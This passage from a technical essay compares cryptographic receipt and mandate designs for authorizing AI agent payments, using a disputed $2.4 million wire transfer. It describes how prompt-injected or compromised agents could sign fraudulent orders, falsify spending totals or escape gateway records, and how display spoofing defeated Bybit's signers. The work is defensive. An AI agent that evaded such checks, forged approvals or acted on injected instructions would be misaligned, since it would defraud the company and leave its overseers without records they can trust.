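With a salt of 128 random bits, an attacker who doesn't know it would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each account number.

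The salt used for a receipt must stay secret. If the company includes it in the file it sends to an auditor, the auditor again needs only 100 million guesses to recover the original value. Websites usually store the salt next to each password digest, because there it only has to make an attacker work on every password separately. Each receipt also needs a new salt, since otherwise two payments to the same account would show the same digest.

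The bank should keep its own copy of the salt, because six months later the digest alone won't show which account the controller approved. If only the company has the salt, the company could lose it, or withhold it when the answer would hurt its case.

### Showing some fields and hiding others

The same technique allows selective disclosure, in which the holder of a receipt reveals some fields and hides the rest. An auditor might need to see the amount but have no reason to see the supplier's account. In Farley's optional extension, the issuer gives each hidden field its own salt of at least 16 bytes and computes a digest for it, called a leaf:

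leaf = SHA-256(0, Canonical(name, salt, value))

The issuer then combines the leaves in pairs until one digest, the root, remains. For four fields:

p = SHA-256(1, leaf₁, leaf₂)

q = SHA-256(1, leaf₃, leaf₄)

root = SHA-256(1, p, q)

This structure is a Merkle tree, and the issuer signs a record that includes the root. To reveal field 1, the holder supplies its name, value and salt, along with leaf₂ and q. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. Including the name prevents the holder from presenting a fee limit of 2.4 million dollars as the amount of the wire. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a combined digest as a field.

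A tree is useful for large records. With a thousand fields, the holder needs to supply only about ten digests to reveal one field. A payment approval has perhaps a dozen fields, and their digests would fit in under 400 bytes, so a plain list would be enough. SD-JWT, an existing standard, uses such a list, and Farley recommends it to anyone who needs to hide fields in a JSON web token but doesn't need a tree.

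The holder chooses which fields of a receipt to reveal, so a genuine receipt can still mislead. A company could show an auditor the real amount of a wire but hide the initiator field, which would show that the controller both proposed and approved the wire. The auditor therefore needs a list of required fields before looking at any receipt, and should reject any receipt that hides one of them.

### Proving that a hidden value meets a rule

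Sometimes a verifier needs to know only that a value satisfies a rule. For example, a company might want to prove that a wire transfer is within the controller's limit without revealing the limit. A zero-knowledge proof can do this by showing the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* includes a working prototype in which an agent has a secret key, some private attributes and a plan of action. The agent sends a gateway a public identifier, a digest of the plan and a proof. According to the paper, the proof shows that the agent knows the secret behind the identifier, that the digest belongs to the plan, and that the plan and the attributes satisfy a policy. The agent reveals neither the plan nor the attributes to the gateway.

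On a desktop computer with an eight-core processor, the agent took about 0.41 seconds to prepare and generate a proof, averaged over 20 runs, and the gateway took 0.31 seconds to check it. The proof was 805 bytes. These times include starting the software from the command line, so a permanently running service would probably be faster. A half-second delay wouldn't matter for a wire that waits three minutes for the controller, but it might for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests.

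The circuit, the set of equations that encodes the rule, had only 531 constraints. Computing a single SHA-256 digest inside such a circuit normally takes tens of thousands, so the prototype probably takes the plan's digest as an input instead of computing it within the proof. If so, the proof doesn't establish that the digest belongs to the plan that was checked against the policy. A proof that did would take longer to generate.

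The paper lists further limits. The public data doesn't identify the policy version, and the prototype doesn't bind the circumstances of the request. The policy is built into the circuit, so changing the policy means recompiling the circuit. The proof system also depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs. No independent party has audited the circuit.

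Farley warns that someone could copy a valid proof of this kind from one receipt to another unless the proof is tied to the root of its receipt's hidden fields. The prototype also has no human approver. Its proof comes from the agent, so it could show that a wire met the company's rules but not that the controller agreed to it. A salted digest and the controller's signature are enough for the 2.4 million dollar wire, because the bank has to know the amount and the account to pay it.

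## Who should sign the receipt?

Four parties could sign a record of the $2.4 million wire: the agent that proposed it, the gateway that checked it against the company's policy, the controller who approved it, and the bank that received it. Any of their signatures would verify, but the signatures differ in what the signer could have known and who could produce a false one.

A signed statement is also better evidence against the signer than for the signer. If the bank signs a statement that it received an order naming the new account, it can't later claim that the order named the old one. The company has less reason to believe the statement when the bank uses it to defend itself, because the bank could have signed whatever suited it.

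### The gateway and the agent

Farley's format, called Acta, puts the signing key in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each call against the policy and signs the result, which is "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval". For the wire, it would first sign a "require_approval" receipt, showing that it held the call for a person to decide. If the call then ran, a later receipt would record how it ended. The format doesn't require the controller's signature on either receipt.

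An Acta receipt may contain little about the payment. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in receipts to protect privacy, so the order's details can appear only as a digest in an optional field. Without that field, the receipt shows only that the gateway allowed some call to the wire tool. A separate receipt type for spending includes the amount and currency but has no field for the payee.

A valid signature proves that someone with the gateway's key reported this policy result. Whoever runs the gateway, or an intruder who takes it over, could sign a false result.

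Farley lets the gateway attach evidence for its decision, such as a claim that somebody authorized the action. The gateway also writes that claim, including the name of the supposed source. A verifier may treat the claim as independent only if the source also signed it, with a key that the verifier obtained elsewhere and knows the gateway doesn't control. The controller could sign such a claim, with the digest of the payment order as its reference. The signed claim would be close to an approval receipt, but it would lack an audience, expiry time and nonce.

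*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires much fuller receipts. Besides the outcome and any approver's identity, each must contain the action and its parameters, what the agent had done earlier in the session, and the policy decision with the reason for it. It must also identify the human user, the service account, the agent and their permissions. But only the AARM system has to sign it. The controller is named in a field that the system could fill in without the controller's involvement.

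Who could forge an AARM receipt depends on where the company installs the system. In a network gateway, the company can keep the signing key separate from the agent. Building the system into the agent's program gives it access to more information, including the user's original request, but malicious code in that program might then reach the signing key, or call a tool directly and leave no receipt. *AARM* treats the whole system as trusted and acknowledges that a compromise would undermine every guarantee.

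Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a system called AgentBound that uses two signatures. An enforcement service compares each proposed action with the agent's permissions, the owner's signed rules and the target website's description of what the action does. The agent signs the resulting receipt, and the service countersigns it:

s₁ = Sign(agent's key, receipt)

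s₂ = Sign(service's key, receipt, s₁, decision)

If different parties hold the two keys, the service can't invent a request that the agent never signed, and the agent can't turn a refusal into a permission. This would help if the agent's developer and the operator blamed each other. It helps less with the wire transfer, because an agent that has read a fraudulent invoice will sign an order to the thief's account just as it would sign one to the supplier's. A company that runs both the agent and the service can also produce both signatures.

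AgentBound also lets an auditor repeat the decision. The receipt identifies the exact versions of the rules, so the auditor can fetch them, apply them to the recorded action and compare the results. This can reveal a decision that the rules didn't support, but not whether the recorded facts were true.

Even two valid signatures may not show that anyone approved an action. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, the receipt for an agent's proposed advertising campaign lists the decision as "Review" and the remaining obligation as "Human Approval". The receipt shows that the campaign needed someone's approval, but not whether anyone gave it. The guarantees also assume that nobody has stolen the owner's or the service's key. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

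### A useful record that outsiders can't check

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* shares a secret with each user, and every message from the user carries a message authentication code (MAC) that covers the user's identity, the session, a digest of the text, a nonce and the time. The agent doesn't have the secret, so it can't forge an instruction from the controller.

This works well inside a company. In a test on nine incidents reconstructed from an earlier study of AI agents, the gateway blocked the harmful action in all nine. A simpler version that checked only what the agent was trying to do blocked four. In the other five, somebody posed as the agent's owner to request an action that the real owner was allowed to take, so the gateway had to check who was making the request.

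The gateway issues a QR-code receipt for each message it accepts. In tests with 25 receipts under eight conditions, an average of 94% verified, although 8% failed even with unaltered images. None of the 25 forgeries made with the wrong key verified.

The bank has more reason to worry about a forger who has the key, because anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges this limit for its MACs on user messages. The company could still use the receipts to settle an internal dispute over who sent a message, if everyone trusts the gateway.

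The receipt also covers the user's message rather than the payment. If the controller writes "pay the March invoice" and the agent fills in the thief's account number, the receipt is the same as it would have been with the right account.

### The approver

In Schrock's format, the approver signs. How much this proves depends on who can use the approver's key, and Schrock defines three classes:

| Class | Where the key is | Who could sign without the approver |
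|---|---|---|
| A | In a phone, computer or security key that requires a PIN or biometric check for each signature | Somebody who has the device and can pass the check |
| B | In software that the approver controls, such as a command-line keychain or a phone app | Somebody who takes over that software or copies the key |
| C | With the operator, which signs after the approver logs in | The operator |

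Class C covers older systems, and Schrock advises against it for new ones. The signature is mathematically as good as any other, but a bank should treat it as the operator's statement that the controller approved, which is little better evidence in the wire dispute than the database row.

The verifier should take a receipt's class from the company's key directory rather than from the receipt's label. The controller signs the context, but the label is outside it, next to the signature, so an operator could change the label from C to A without invalidating the signature.

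The directory could be wrong too. In class A, the device signs a flag confirming that the user passed the PIN or biometric check, but ordinary software could set the same flag and sign it with a key on a server. The company can rule this out when it enrolls the key by collecting an attestation, a statement from the device's manufacturer that the key is in genuine hardware. Schrock recommends attestation but doesn't require it. If the operator alone signs the directory, Schrock tells verifiers to give every signature the weight of class C.

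If a class A key is properly enrolled, its signature shows that somebody unlocked the controller's device and signed this exact order. The operator can't produce that signature alone, but it could still try to trick the controller by displaying one order and sending the phone the digest of another.

In Schrock's format, the controller also signs refusals. This protects the controller if the company later asks who blocked an urgent payment. It also stops the operator from inventing a refusal, though the operator could still hide a real one.

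Proof's x401, in production since October 2026, also produces signed evidence of a person's approval, using a key that Proof describes as hardware-protected. The key could be in the approver's phone, where Proof can't use it to sign for them, or in a secure server. If Proof runs that server, the evidence is closer to class C, however carefully Proof checked the person's identity. A bank should find out which arrangement x401 uses before relying on it.

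An approver can also sign in advance, as with delegation receipts and payment mandates. The signature then covers a set of limits rather than one particular wire transfer.

### The service that receives the call

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that the agent calls signs a record of what the service observed. For the wire transfer, that service is the bank. The company is the agent's owner, the party that deployed the agent and will later want to know what it did.

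Sello publishes its receipts in a public log, so the bank has to encrypt each one with the company's public key. If the agent supplied that key, a compromised agent could supply a different one, and the company would be unable to read the receipts. Sello therefore puts the key inside the authorization token, the credential that the agent shows the bank. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so changing the key invalidates the signature.

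The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent sends the payment order with its token. The bank checks the issuer's signature and takes the company's encryption key from the token.
2. The bank carries out the order or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a record with the type of action, a digest of the input, a digest of the output, the result and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the record with the company's key.
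5. The bank signs the encrypted record, along with a readable header that identifies the bank's signing key, the log and a digest of the token.
6. The bank sends the signed record to a log, usually one listed in the token, and the log returns proof that it has added the record.

To see what the agent did, the company computes the token's digest and retrieves every log entry with that digest. It checks the log's proof and the bank's signature on each entry, then decrypts the record with its private key.

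Receipts take little computing time to create and verify. On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, Figuera measured a median of 0.454 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.281 milliseconds to verify one. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the action. The company could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These figures exclude network time because the test used a mock log in the same program. A real log would add at least one round trip, and more delay if it adds entries in batches. Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This avoids delaying the payment, but if the bank's system crashed between the two steps, the wire might go out without a receipt.

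A valid Sello receipt proves that the bank, or someone with its key, reported receiving an input with this digest and producing this result. The agent and the operator can't forge it. If a thief steals the bank's key, Sello uses the log's own timestamps to decide which receipts still count.

The digests limit what the company can learn from the receipt. In the wire dispute, the company could compare the receipt with the order it meant to send. A mismatch would show that the bank received a different order, but the company would need a copy of that order to find the other account number, and the agent may have deleted or falsified its copy. Sello allows services to add their own fields, so a bank should include the amount and the account in receipts for payments.

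The company may also struggle to use the receipt as evidence. An auditor can check the bank's signature without the company's help but can't read the encrypted record. Figuera doesn't specify how the company would prove what the record contains. The company could do so by handing over its private key, but that key also decrypts all its other receipts. Figuera suggests a future version in which the service also encrypts each receipt for a regulator, but nobody has built it.

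The token's issuer has more power than Figuera's threat model suggests. Figuera assumes that attackers lack the services' signing keys and the owner's private key, but doesn't make the same assumption about the issuer's key. An operator that also issued the tokens could put its own encryption key in one. The company couldn't read the resulting receipts, and without a copy of the token it couldn't even find them.

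### Should a party write its own record?

Figuera's case for Sello starts from a conflict of interest in today's tools for monitoring agents, which collect records from the agent's own software or from systems that its operator controls. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the records come from the program that misbehaved. If the operator is at fault, it can change the records before the owner sees them. Figuera argues that the record should come from an independent party who was present, and points to the long history of witnesses and notaries.

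The wire transfer example gives a strong reason not to let the operator sign alone. The company suspects that somebody changed the account number on the operator's platform. A receipt signed only by the platform can't rule this out, because a dishonest platform would also sign a false receipt.

The bank isn't neutral either, because it stands to lose if the company can show that the bank paid the wrong account. Its receipt is still useful because it commits the bank to one version of events before the dispute begins. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several independent services, but a wire may involve only one service that the agent calls.

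The case for operator signing is mostly practical, because a company can install a gateway without asking its bank to change anything. Farley lists eleven implementations of Acta and reports more than 10,000 downloads a month. Eight of the implementations come from Farley's organizations. The other three, from Microsoft, Amazon's AWS and the Sigstore project, read receipts, evaluate policies or provide a log, but don't sign receipts. This is a modest start, but a company could begin using the software today.

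The operator's signature also exposes later edits by anyone without the key. Somebody outside still needs a copy of each receipt or its digest to catch edits by the operator itself. Farley's draft includes a proof of concept that sends receipts to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, so the operator can't quietly backdate a replacement.

A gateway can also record the wires it refuses. Those orders never reach the bank, so the bank has nothing to sign. A company investigating a series of fraudulent attempts would need the gateway's receipts.

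Receiver signing has hardly begun. Figuera says that Sello has no adoption and that services "wouldn't" issue receiver-signed receipts in 2026. He suggests this could change if regulators required the receipts, payment systems settled only with services that issued them, or customers paid more for those services.

Figuera may be too pessimistic about receiver signing, as distinct from his full protocol. He compares Sello with seven other systems and reports that none has the receiving service sign. But he says one of them, Signet, lets a tool server sign its responses with its own key, which seems to be the same thing. A bank could sign its responses without a public log or a new kind of token, and send them straight to the company. The bank and the company already have a contract about how the bank authenticates payments, so a large customer could ask to have signed responses included in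 it.

A company can start signing at its own gateway without waiting for the bank, but it would be a mistake to present those signatures to outsiders as proof that the controller approved anything.

### Which signatures a large payment needs

The table shows what each signature can establish, assuming the signer includes the exact order. "Reported" means that an outsider has to trust the signer's statement.

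| Signer | Did the controller approve? | Did policy permit it? | Did the bank receive it? | Did the bank execute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Reported, if the agent signs the result |
| Gateway or enforcement service | Reported | Yes, as the gateway applied the policy | No evidence | Reported, if the gateway sees the result |
| Controller, with a class A or B key | Yes, if nobody else used the key | No, but the signature fixes the policy version | No evidence | No evidence |
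| Operator, with a class C key | Reported | No, but the signature fixes the policy version | No evidence | No evidence |
| Bank | No evidence | Only the bank's own rules | Yes, as an admission by the bank | Reported, but binding on the bank |

For the $2.4 million wire, the company needs at least the controller's signature, made with a class A key before the payment, and the bank's signature on both the order it received and the result. With only the controller's signature, the bank could claim that it received a different order, and with only the bank's, the operator could have invented the approval. If the two signed orders name different accounts, somebody changed the order between the controller's phone and the bank. If both name the thief's account, the order was changed before the controller signed it.

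The gateway's signature is worth adding because it shows which rule applied and records attempts that never reached the bank. The agent's signature adds the least, though it may help trace which agent made the request.

An outsider must also be able to check that the signatures refer to the same payment. Acta offers an optional shared reference for this purpose, but it covers only the agent, the type of action, the permissions required and the time. Two wires to different accounts could therefore have the same reference if one agent requested them at the same moment. Schrock warns that digests from different formats may not match even when they describe the same action. The simplest solution is for the gateway and the bank to include the action digest from the controller's receipt in their own receipts. The bank should recompute that digest from the order it received, because if it only copied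 the value, its signature would add nothing to the company's claim.

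## Can one approval cover many actions?

The controller took three and a half minutes to approve the $2.4 million wire. If the agent also proposed 200 supplier payments a day, approving them at that pace would take almost twelve hours. The company could add approvers, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The alternative is a mandate, in which the controller signs a set of limits once, such as "these suppliers, up to $5,000 each, until Friday", and the agent acts within them without asking again.

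With a receipt for a single action, the bank computes the order's digest and checks it against the one in the receipt. When the controller signs a mandate, the payment doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to hash. The bank must instead read the mandate's limits and decide whether the payment falls within them. That works only if a program can evaluate the limits and the bank and the company interpret them the same way. The answer can also depend on facts outside the mandate, such as how much the agent has already spent.

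### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a general format for such permissions. It is a draft by one author, whose company, Authproof, also offers a hosted service for it. Despite the name, a delegation receipt is a mandate. The user signs:

- a scope, which lists allowed and denied actions as pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "read" and "email"
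- boundaries, which are prohibitions that the agent's developer can't override later
- a time window
- a digest of the instructions that the developer gives the agent
- optionally, a commitment to the state of the model that will run.

The signed receipt then goes to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and proof that the receipt is in the log. The agent may not start until that proof arrives, so nobody can write a receipt after an incident and backdate it.

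Before every action, the agent's software runs up to fifteen checks. It looks for a revocation, verifies the signature, and compares the action with the time window, the scope and the boundaries. It also recomputes the digest of the developer's current instructions. If the developer has changed them since the approval, for example to favor a particular supplier, the digest no longer matches and the software stops the action. An outsider who doesn't trust the agent's software would have to repeat these checks, and would need the instructions as they stood at the time.

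If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that somebody with the user's key allowed this kind of action during this period, but not that the user wanted this particular action. In Nelson's example, a receipt for managing a calendar is still technically valid after the agent has sent 400 emails. To catch such cases, the protocol adds a trust score that falls when the agent behaves oddly, but the score isn't in the receipt. None of the fifteen checks adds up what the agent has spent.

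The model commitment also doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. It is a digest of the model's name and version, its system prompt, its settings and the receipt's own digest. The name and version are only labels, so if a provider retrained the model without changing them, the commitment would stay the same.

The draft needs more work before anybody relies on it. Its detailed algorithm verifies the signature over a stored copy of the signed data, then reads the scope from the receipt's other fields without checking that they match the copy. An attacker could widen the scope in those fields, leave the copy unchanged, and still pass the signature check. A shorter version of the algorithm in the same draft avoids this. The replay check is also ambiguous. As described, it blocks only simultaneous uses of a receipt, but the pseudocode appears to refuse any second use in the same session, which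 would defeat the purpose of a standing permission.

Nelson is more persuasive on how people choose limits. Users grant too much to avoid interruptions, or grant too little, get interrupted, and widen the scope in frustration. Nelson therefore suggests running the agent on mock data first, recording what it tries to do, and showing the user a plain summary to edit and sign. An agent that only reads email would then get permission only to read it. But the protocol also has a "guided mode" that approves the summary automatically, so a company that uses it may have signed limits that nobody has read.

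### AP2 mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is specifically for purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says two FIDO working groups will continue standardizing it. Older articles describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, but FARIGATE, a vendor whose gate checks AP2 payments, notes that version 0.2 works differently.

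Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. A payment mandate shows that the agent may pay for them, and goes to the credential provider (the source of the card or other means of payment), the card network and the merchant's payment processor.

Each kind can be open or closed. If the user is present, the user sees the finished cart and signs closed mandates for that one purchase, which resemble an approval receipt. If the user will be away, the user signs open mandates containing limits, and the agent later signs the closed ones:

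1. The user reviews the limits on a screen that no language model controls. The open mandates, once signed, also contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the digest of the merchant's signed cart.
4. The credential provider verifies the signatures, compares the payment with the user's limits, and releases a payment token.
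5. The merchant compares the purchase with the user's limits and with its own cart, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

The agent reveals only the limits that apply to the purchase. IETF's *Delegate SD-JWT* (2026), a draft extension of the SD-JWT standard for this kind of delegation, describes how an agent can prove to one merchant that it may buy there without revealing which other merchants the user allowed.

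AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behavior. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage, but a hijacked agent can still make a bad purchase within them.

AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign the mandate in place of the user. Such a mandate is only the provider's statement that the user agreed, so a bank should give it about as much weight as a class C signature in Schrock's format.

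An AP2 mandate might not have stopped the $2.4 million wire either. It identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and perhaps a website, but not by a bank account. This is enough for card payments, because the merchant's payment processor already knows where to send the money. For a wire, a mandate that named only the supplier could have allowed a payment to the thief's account. AP2 lets developers define new limits, and a company would need to define one for the account number.

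### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a similar format that Mastercard developed with Google. Each layer except the last contains the public key that must sign the next one:

| Layer | Signer | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's email address, the card's last four digits, the user's device key | About a year |
| 2 | User's device | Either the final purchase, or limits and the agent's key | About 15 minutes for a final purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
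| 3 | Agent, if the user set limits | The final purchase, with separate parts for the card network and the merchant | About 5 minutes |

A verifier who trusts the credential provider's key can follow the chain to the agent's signature. Because the third layer expires quickly, a stolen purchase authorization soon becomes useless, even if the user's limits are valid for a month.

Programs enforce the limits on amounts, payees and merchants. Brand, color and size are included only for information, so shoes in the wrong size could pass every check.

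As of April 2026, the specification was a draft, version 0.1. Anyone may contribute, but Mastercard maintains it. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced that Mastercard would build the specification into its own service for agent payments, so Mastercard is likely to be its main early user. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for agents that shop online, specifies that AP2 mandates apply only when the merchant and the agent's platform both support them.

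### Two purchases under one budget

Suppose an office manager signs a mandate that lets an agent spend up to $500 in total at two named merchants within a week. On Monday the agent spends $300 at the first merchant. On Wednesday it tries to spend $250 at the second.

| Check | Monday, 300 dollars | Wednesday, 250 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Is the manager's signature genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this a named merchant? | Yes | Yes |
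| Is it within the week? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this purchase 500 dollars or less? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the total so far 500 dollars or less? | Yes, 300 | No, 550 |

Only the last check stops the second purchase, and nobody can do it from the mandate alone, because the mandate is identical on Monday and Wednesday. The second merchant could verify everything the agent presents and still not know about the 300 dollars.

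AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget limit that handles this correctly. A payment passes if

spent so far + new payment ≤ maximum

and the verifier must then add the payment to the running total. Every system that can approve a payment under the mandate has to use the same total. If the credential provider had two servers with separate totals, one could approve the 300 dollars and the other the 250. Even with one total, two purchases that arrive together could both pass unless the server checks and updates the total in a single step. Schrock's one-time approvals have the same problem with a limit of one use, which is why they need a shared record of used approvals.

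The agent shouldn't keep the spending total, because a hijacked agent could falsify it. AP2's protection against double spending is weaker than its budget rule because it relies on the agent not to sign overlapping purchases under one mandate, and a hijacked agent could ignore that restriction. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject such purchases but doesn't require them to. A company that relies on a budget should ask its provider who keeps the total.

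Some designs deliberately leave the running total out of the verifier. In MPCP's *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)*, a format for payments in digital assets, each verifier compares only the current payment with the maximum. A separate "session authority" tracks the spending and stops issuing payment authorizations when the money runs out. Many verifiers can then work in parallel without sharing anything. But a merchant has to trust the session authority's count, because its own check would pass both the 300-dollar and the 250-dollar payments.

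The manager could avoid a total shared between merchants by giving each a budget of 250 dollars. Each merchant would keep its own total, and the agent could never spend more than 500 dollars altogether. But the first merchant would refuse the 300-dollar purchase, which the manager would have allowed.

A budget can also fail when a customer changes its limit. Dakota, whose payment service lets agents spend under mandates, used to require customers who wanted a new limit to cancel the mandate and create another, which reset the recorded spending to zero. Now the total carries over when the limit changes. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left.

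AP2 has an unresolved problem with units. It records payments in cents, but its example of a budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A verifier that compared the two numbers directly would refuse a 300-dollar payment under a 500-dollar budget, because 30,000 is more than 500. It would be worse if a manager's software wrote the 500-dollar budget as 50000 and the verifier read that as dollars, because the agent could then spend 50,000 dollars.

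A reviewer could add up the signed payment receipts, but if somebody withheld Monday's, the total would be only 250 dollars. *Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026) argues that mandate protocols alone don't give outsiders a record they can reconcile with the payment system's data, and proposes an audit format to provide one.

### When one agent delegates to another

The office manager's agent might pass part of the job to a second agent that specializes in furniture. Nobody can delegate authority they don't have, so the second agent may do only what every link in the chain allows:

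authority = manager's own authority ∩ first grant ∩ second grant

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both". If the company lets the manager spend up to 400 dollars, a mandate for 500 dollars authorizes only 400, even if the signature is valid.

Nelson enforces part of this rule. A receipt for a second agent must permit less than the receipt above it, so an agent can't hand over the whole job. The new receipt must also keep all of the earlier one's prohibitions and fall within its time window.

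Nelson's treatment of the user's own authority is weaker. The receipt can include a digest of the user's roles and permissions at the time of signing, and the verifier can compare it with a digest of the current ones. If they differ, the default is to allow the action and recommend a new authorization. An agent could therefore keep buying after the company had taken away the manager's right to spend. A stricter setting blocks the action, but it would also block it if the manager had only joined another mailing group that counts among those permissions. A matching digest shows only that the roles and permissions haven't changed, not that the manager ever had enough authority. For a large payment, the verifier should look up the manager's current limit.

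Total spending can exceed the approved limit even when each delegated grant is below it. If the first agent has a 500-dollar limit and gives two other agents 400 dollars each, those two could spend 800 dollars together. To prevent this, all three agents need to draw on the same running total. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents.

### Is a budget consent to every choice?

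The case for mandates is that people have limited attention. A controller who signs one mandate for 200 routine payments has more time for the $2.4 million wire, and may think harder about the mandate than about any one of the 200 requests.

The objection is that a person can agree to a budget without agreeing to everything the agent does with it. PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking. Retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, yet only 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments.

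The Legal Context Protocol is meant to narrow this gap. According to PYMNTS, it records the terms the merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. If the shopper later disputes the fare, the record could show that the merchant disclosed it was nonrefundable. That helps the merchant more than the shopper, because it proves that the agent accepted the terms, not that the shopper would have.

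Halting a purchase goes further, because it replaces the mandate with approval of one specific action. Similarly, in AP2, a merchant or credential provider that can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits can bring the user back to approve it. But if an agent splits the vacation into ten charges of 290 dollars, it would never reach a price threshold of 1,000 dollars unless somebody added up the charges.

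The shopper could instead put "refundable fares only" in the mandate. Somebody would have to define that limit in a form that programs can check, and the merchant would have to state in the signed cart whether the fare is refundable. This is practical for a few common conditions, but nobody can list every choice in advance. Mandates therefore suit purchases where the worst result within the limits is tolerable. The controller might reasonably sign one for routine payments to suppliers' known accounts, but still approve each wire above $100,000 individually.

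## Does a valid receipt show that the approver understood the action?

No, because the controller approves what a screen shows, while the phone signs a digest, and the signature doesn't record what the screen showed. If the screen showed the supplier's usual account while the phone signed the digest of an order naming the thief's account, the receipt would still pass every check. Six months later, it would be strong evidence that the controller had approved the payment to the thief.

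A passkey does nothing to prevent this because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, the device signs the challenge without displaying it. The phone asks for a fingerprint or PIN, while the amount and account number appear only on the page or app that requested the signature. Whoever controls that page or app decides what the controller believes the signature is for, even if the key is on the controller's own phone.

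Schrock calls this "the gravest risk in this protocol" and limits the claims for EP accordingly. An earlier version of the draft claimed that a receipt proved the approver had seen an accurate display. Schrock dropped the claim after another draft's author pointed out that nobody could check it afterwards. *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), a draft format for similar evidence, treats the problem as out of scope. Its signature links what the person signed to what the system executes, but not to what the person saw.

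### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, using signatures that were all genuine. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the loss at $1.46 billion and notes that major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

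Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which holds cryptocurrency offline, and at least three authorized people had to sign each transaction. That day the signers meant to make a routine transfer to a hot wallet, which stays online for everyday use. They reviewed the transaction on a web page from Safe{Wallet}, the outside supplier of the wallet software, and approved it on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key.

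According to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, whose account appears in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the device received different data. The signers actually approved a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Once the thieves had three valid signatures, they emptied it. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) count 401,347 ether among the stolen assets in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

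Bybit (2025) announced that the forensic review had found that its signers were "totally" deceived, and that two outside firms had found no sign that its own infrastructure was compromised. The exchange lost the money through a display that another company ran. Any company that lets an outside operator run its approval screen faces much the same risk.

Accounts differ on how easily Bybit's signers could have caught the false request. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the funds, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues at the security consultancy NCC Group reconstructed how the genuine and false requests would have looked on a signer's device and found them easy to confuse, because people can't read the underlying data. One technical field did differ, but Bybit had approved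 a legitimate transaction of the same type about five weeks earlier. Some hardware wallets would have shown the request as labeled fields, and others would have asked the user to sign it blind.

Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same supplier's page. Schrock's two approvers would be just as exposed if both used the operator's screen. Bybit also had software that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such software often looks for unusual patterns, and a transaction that someone was tricked into approving may look normal.

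### Tying the display to the signed record

The simplest remedy is for the signing app to build its display from the same action record that it hashes. Schrock requires this and forbids the app from using a separately supplied description. Without the rule, the agent could send a payment order for the thief's account with a summary that reads "March invoice, usual supplier", and the controller might see only the summary. Gervais makes the same recommendation in *What proof of human presence must mean*. The agent may explain why it recommends an action, but the critical details should come from the record that the executing service will enforce.

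In EP's own example, the action record protects privacy by containing a digest of the beneficiary's account number, so a screen built strictly from the record would show the controller 64 meaningless characters. To show the real number, the app must get the number and its salt from somewhere else, hash them, and compare the result with the record before displaying anything. Schrock's rule for hashed values requires only that the executing system be able to recompute them, so a company adopting EP should check that its signing app can too.

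The agent's stated reason for the request needs different treatment, because an agent that has read a fraudulent invoice may repeat the thief's arguments. Schrock calls for signing apps to show the reason as plain text, with no links, in a style that marks it as the agent's unverified claim. When two people must approve, a dishonest platform could give each of them a different reason, so verifiers that support the reason field must check that the reasons match. Schrock also forbids policy software from relaxing any requirement because of what the agent wrote.

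A bank can't tell from an ordinary receipt whether the app followed these rules. EP therefore has an optional presentation-binding profile, which uses a digest of the displayed content:

display digest = SHA-256(displayed content)

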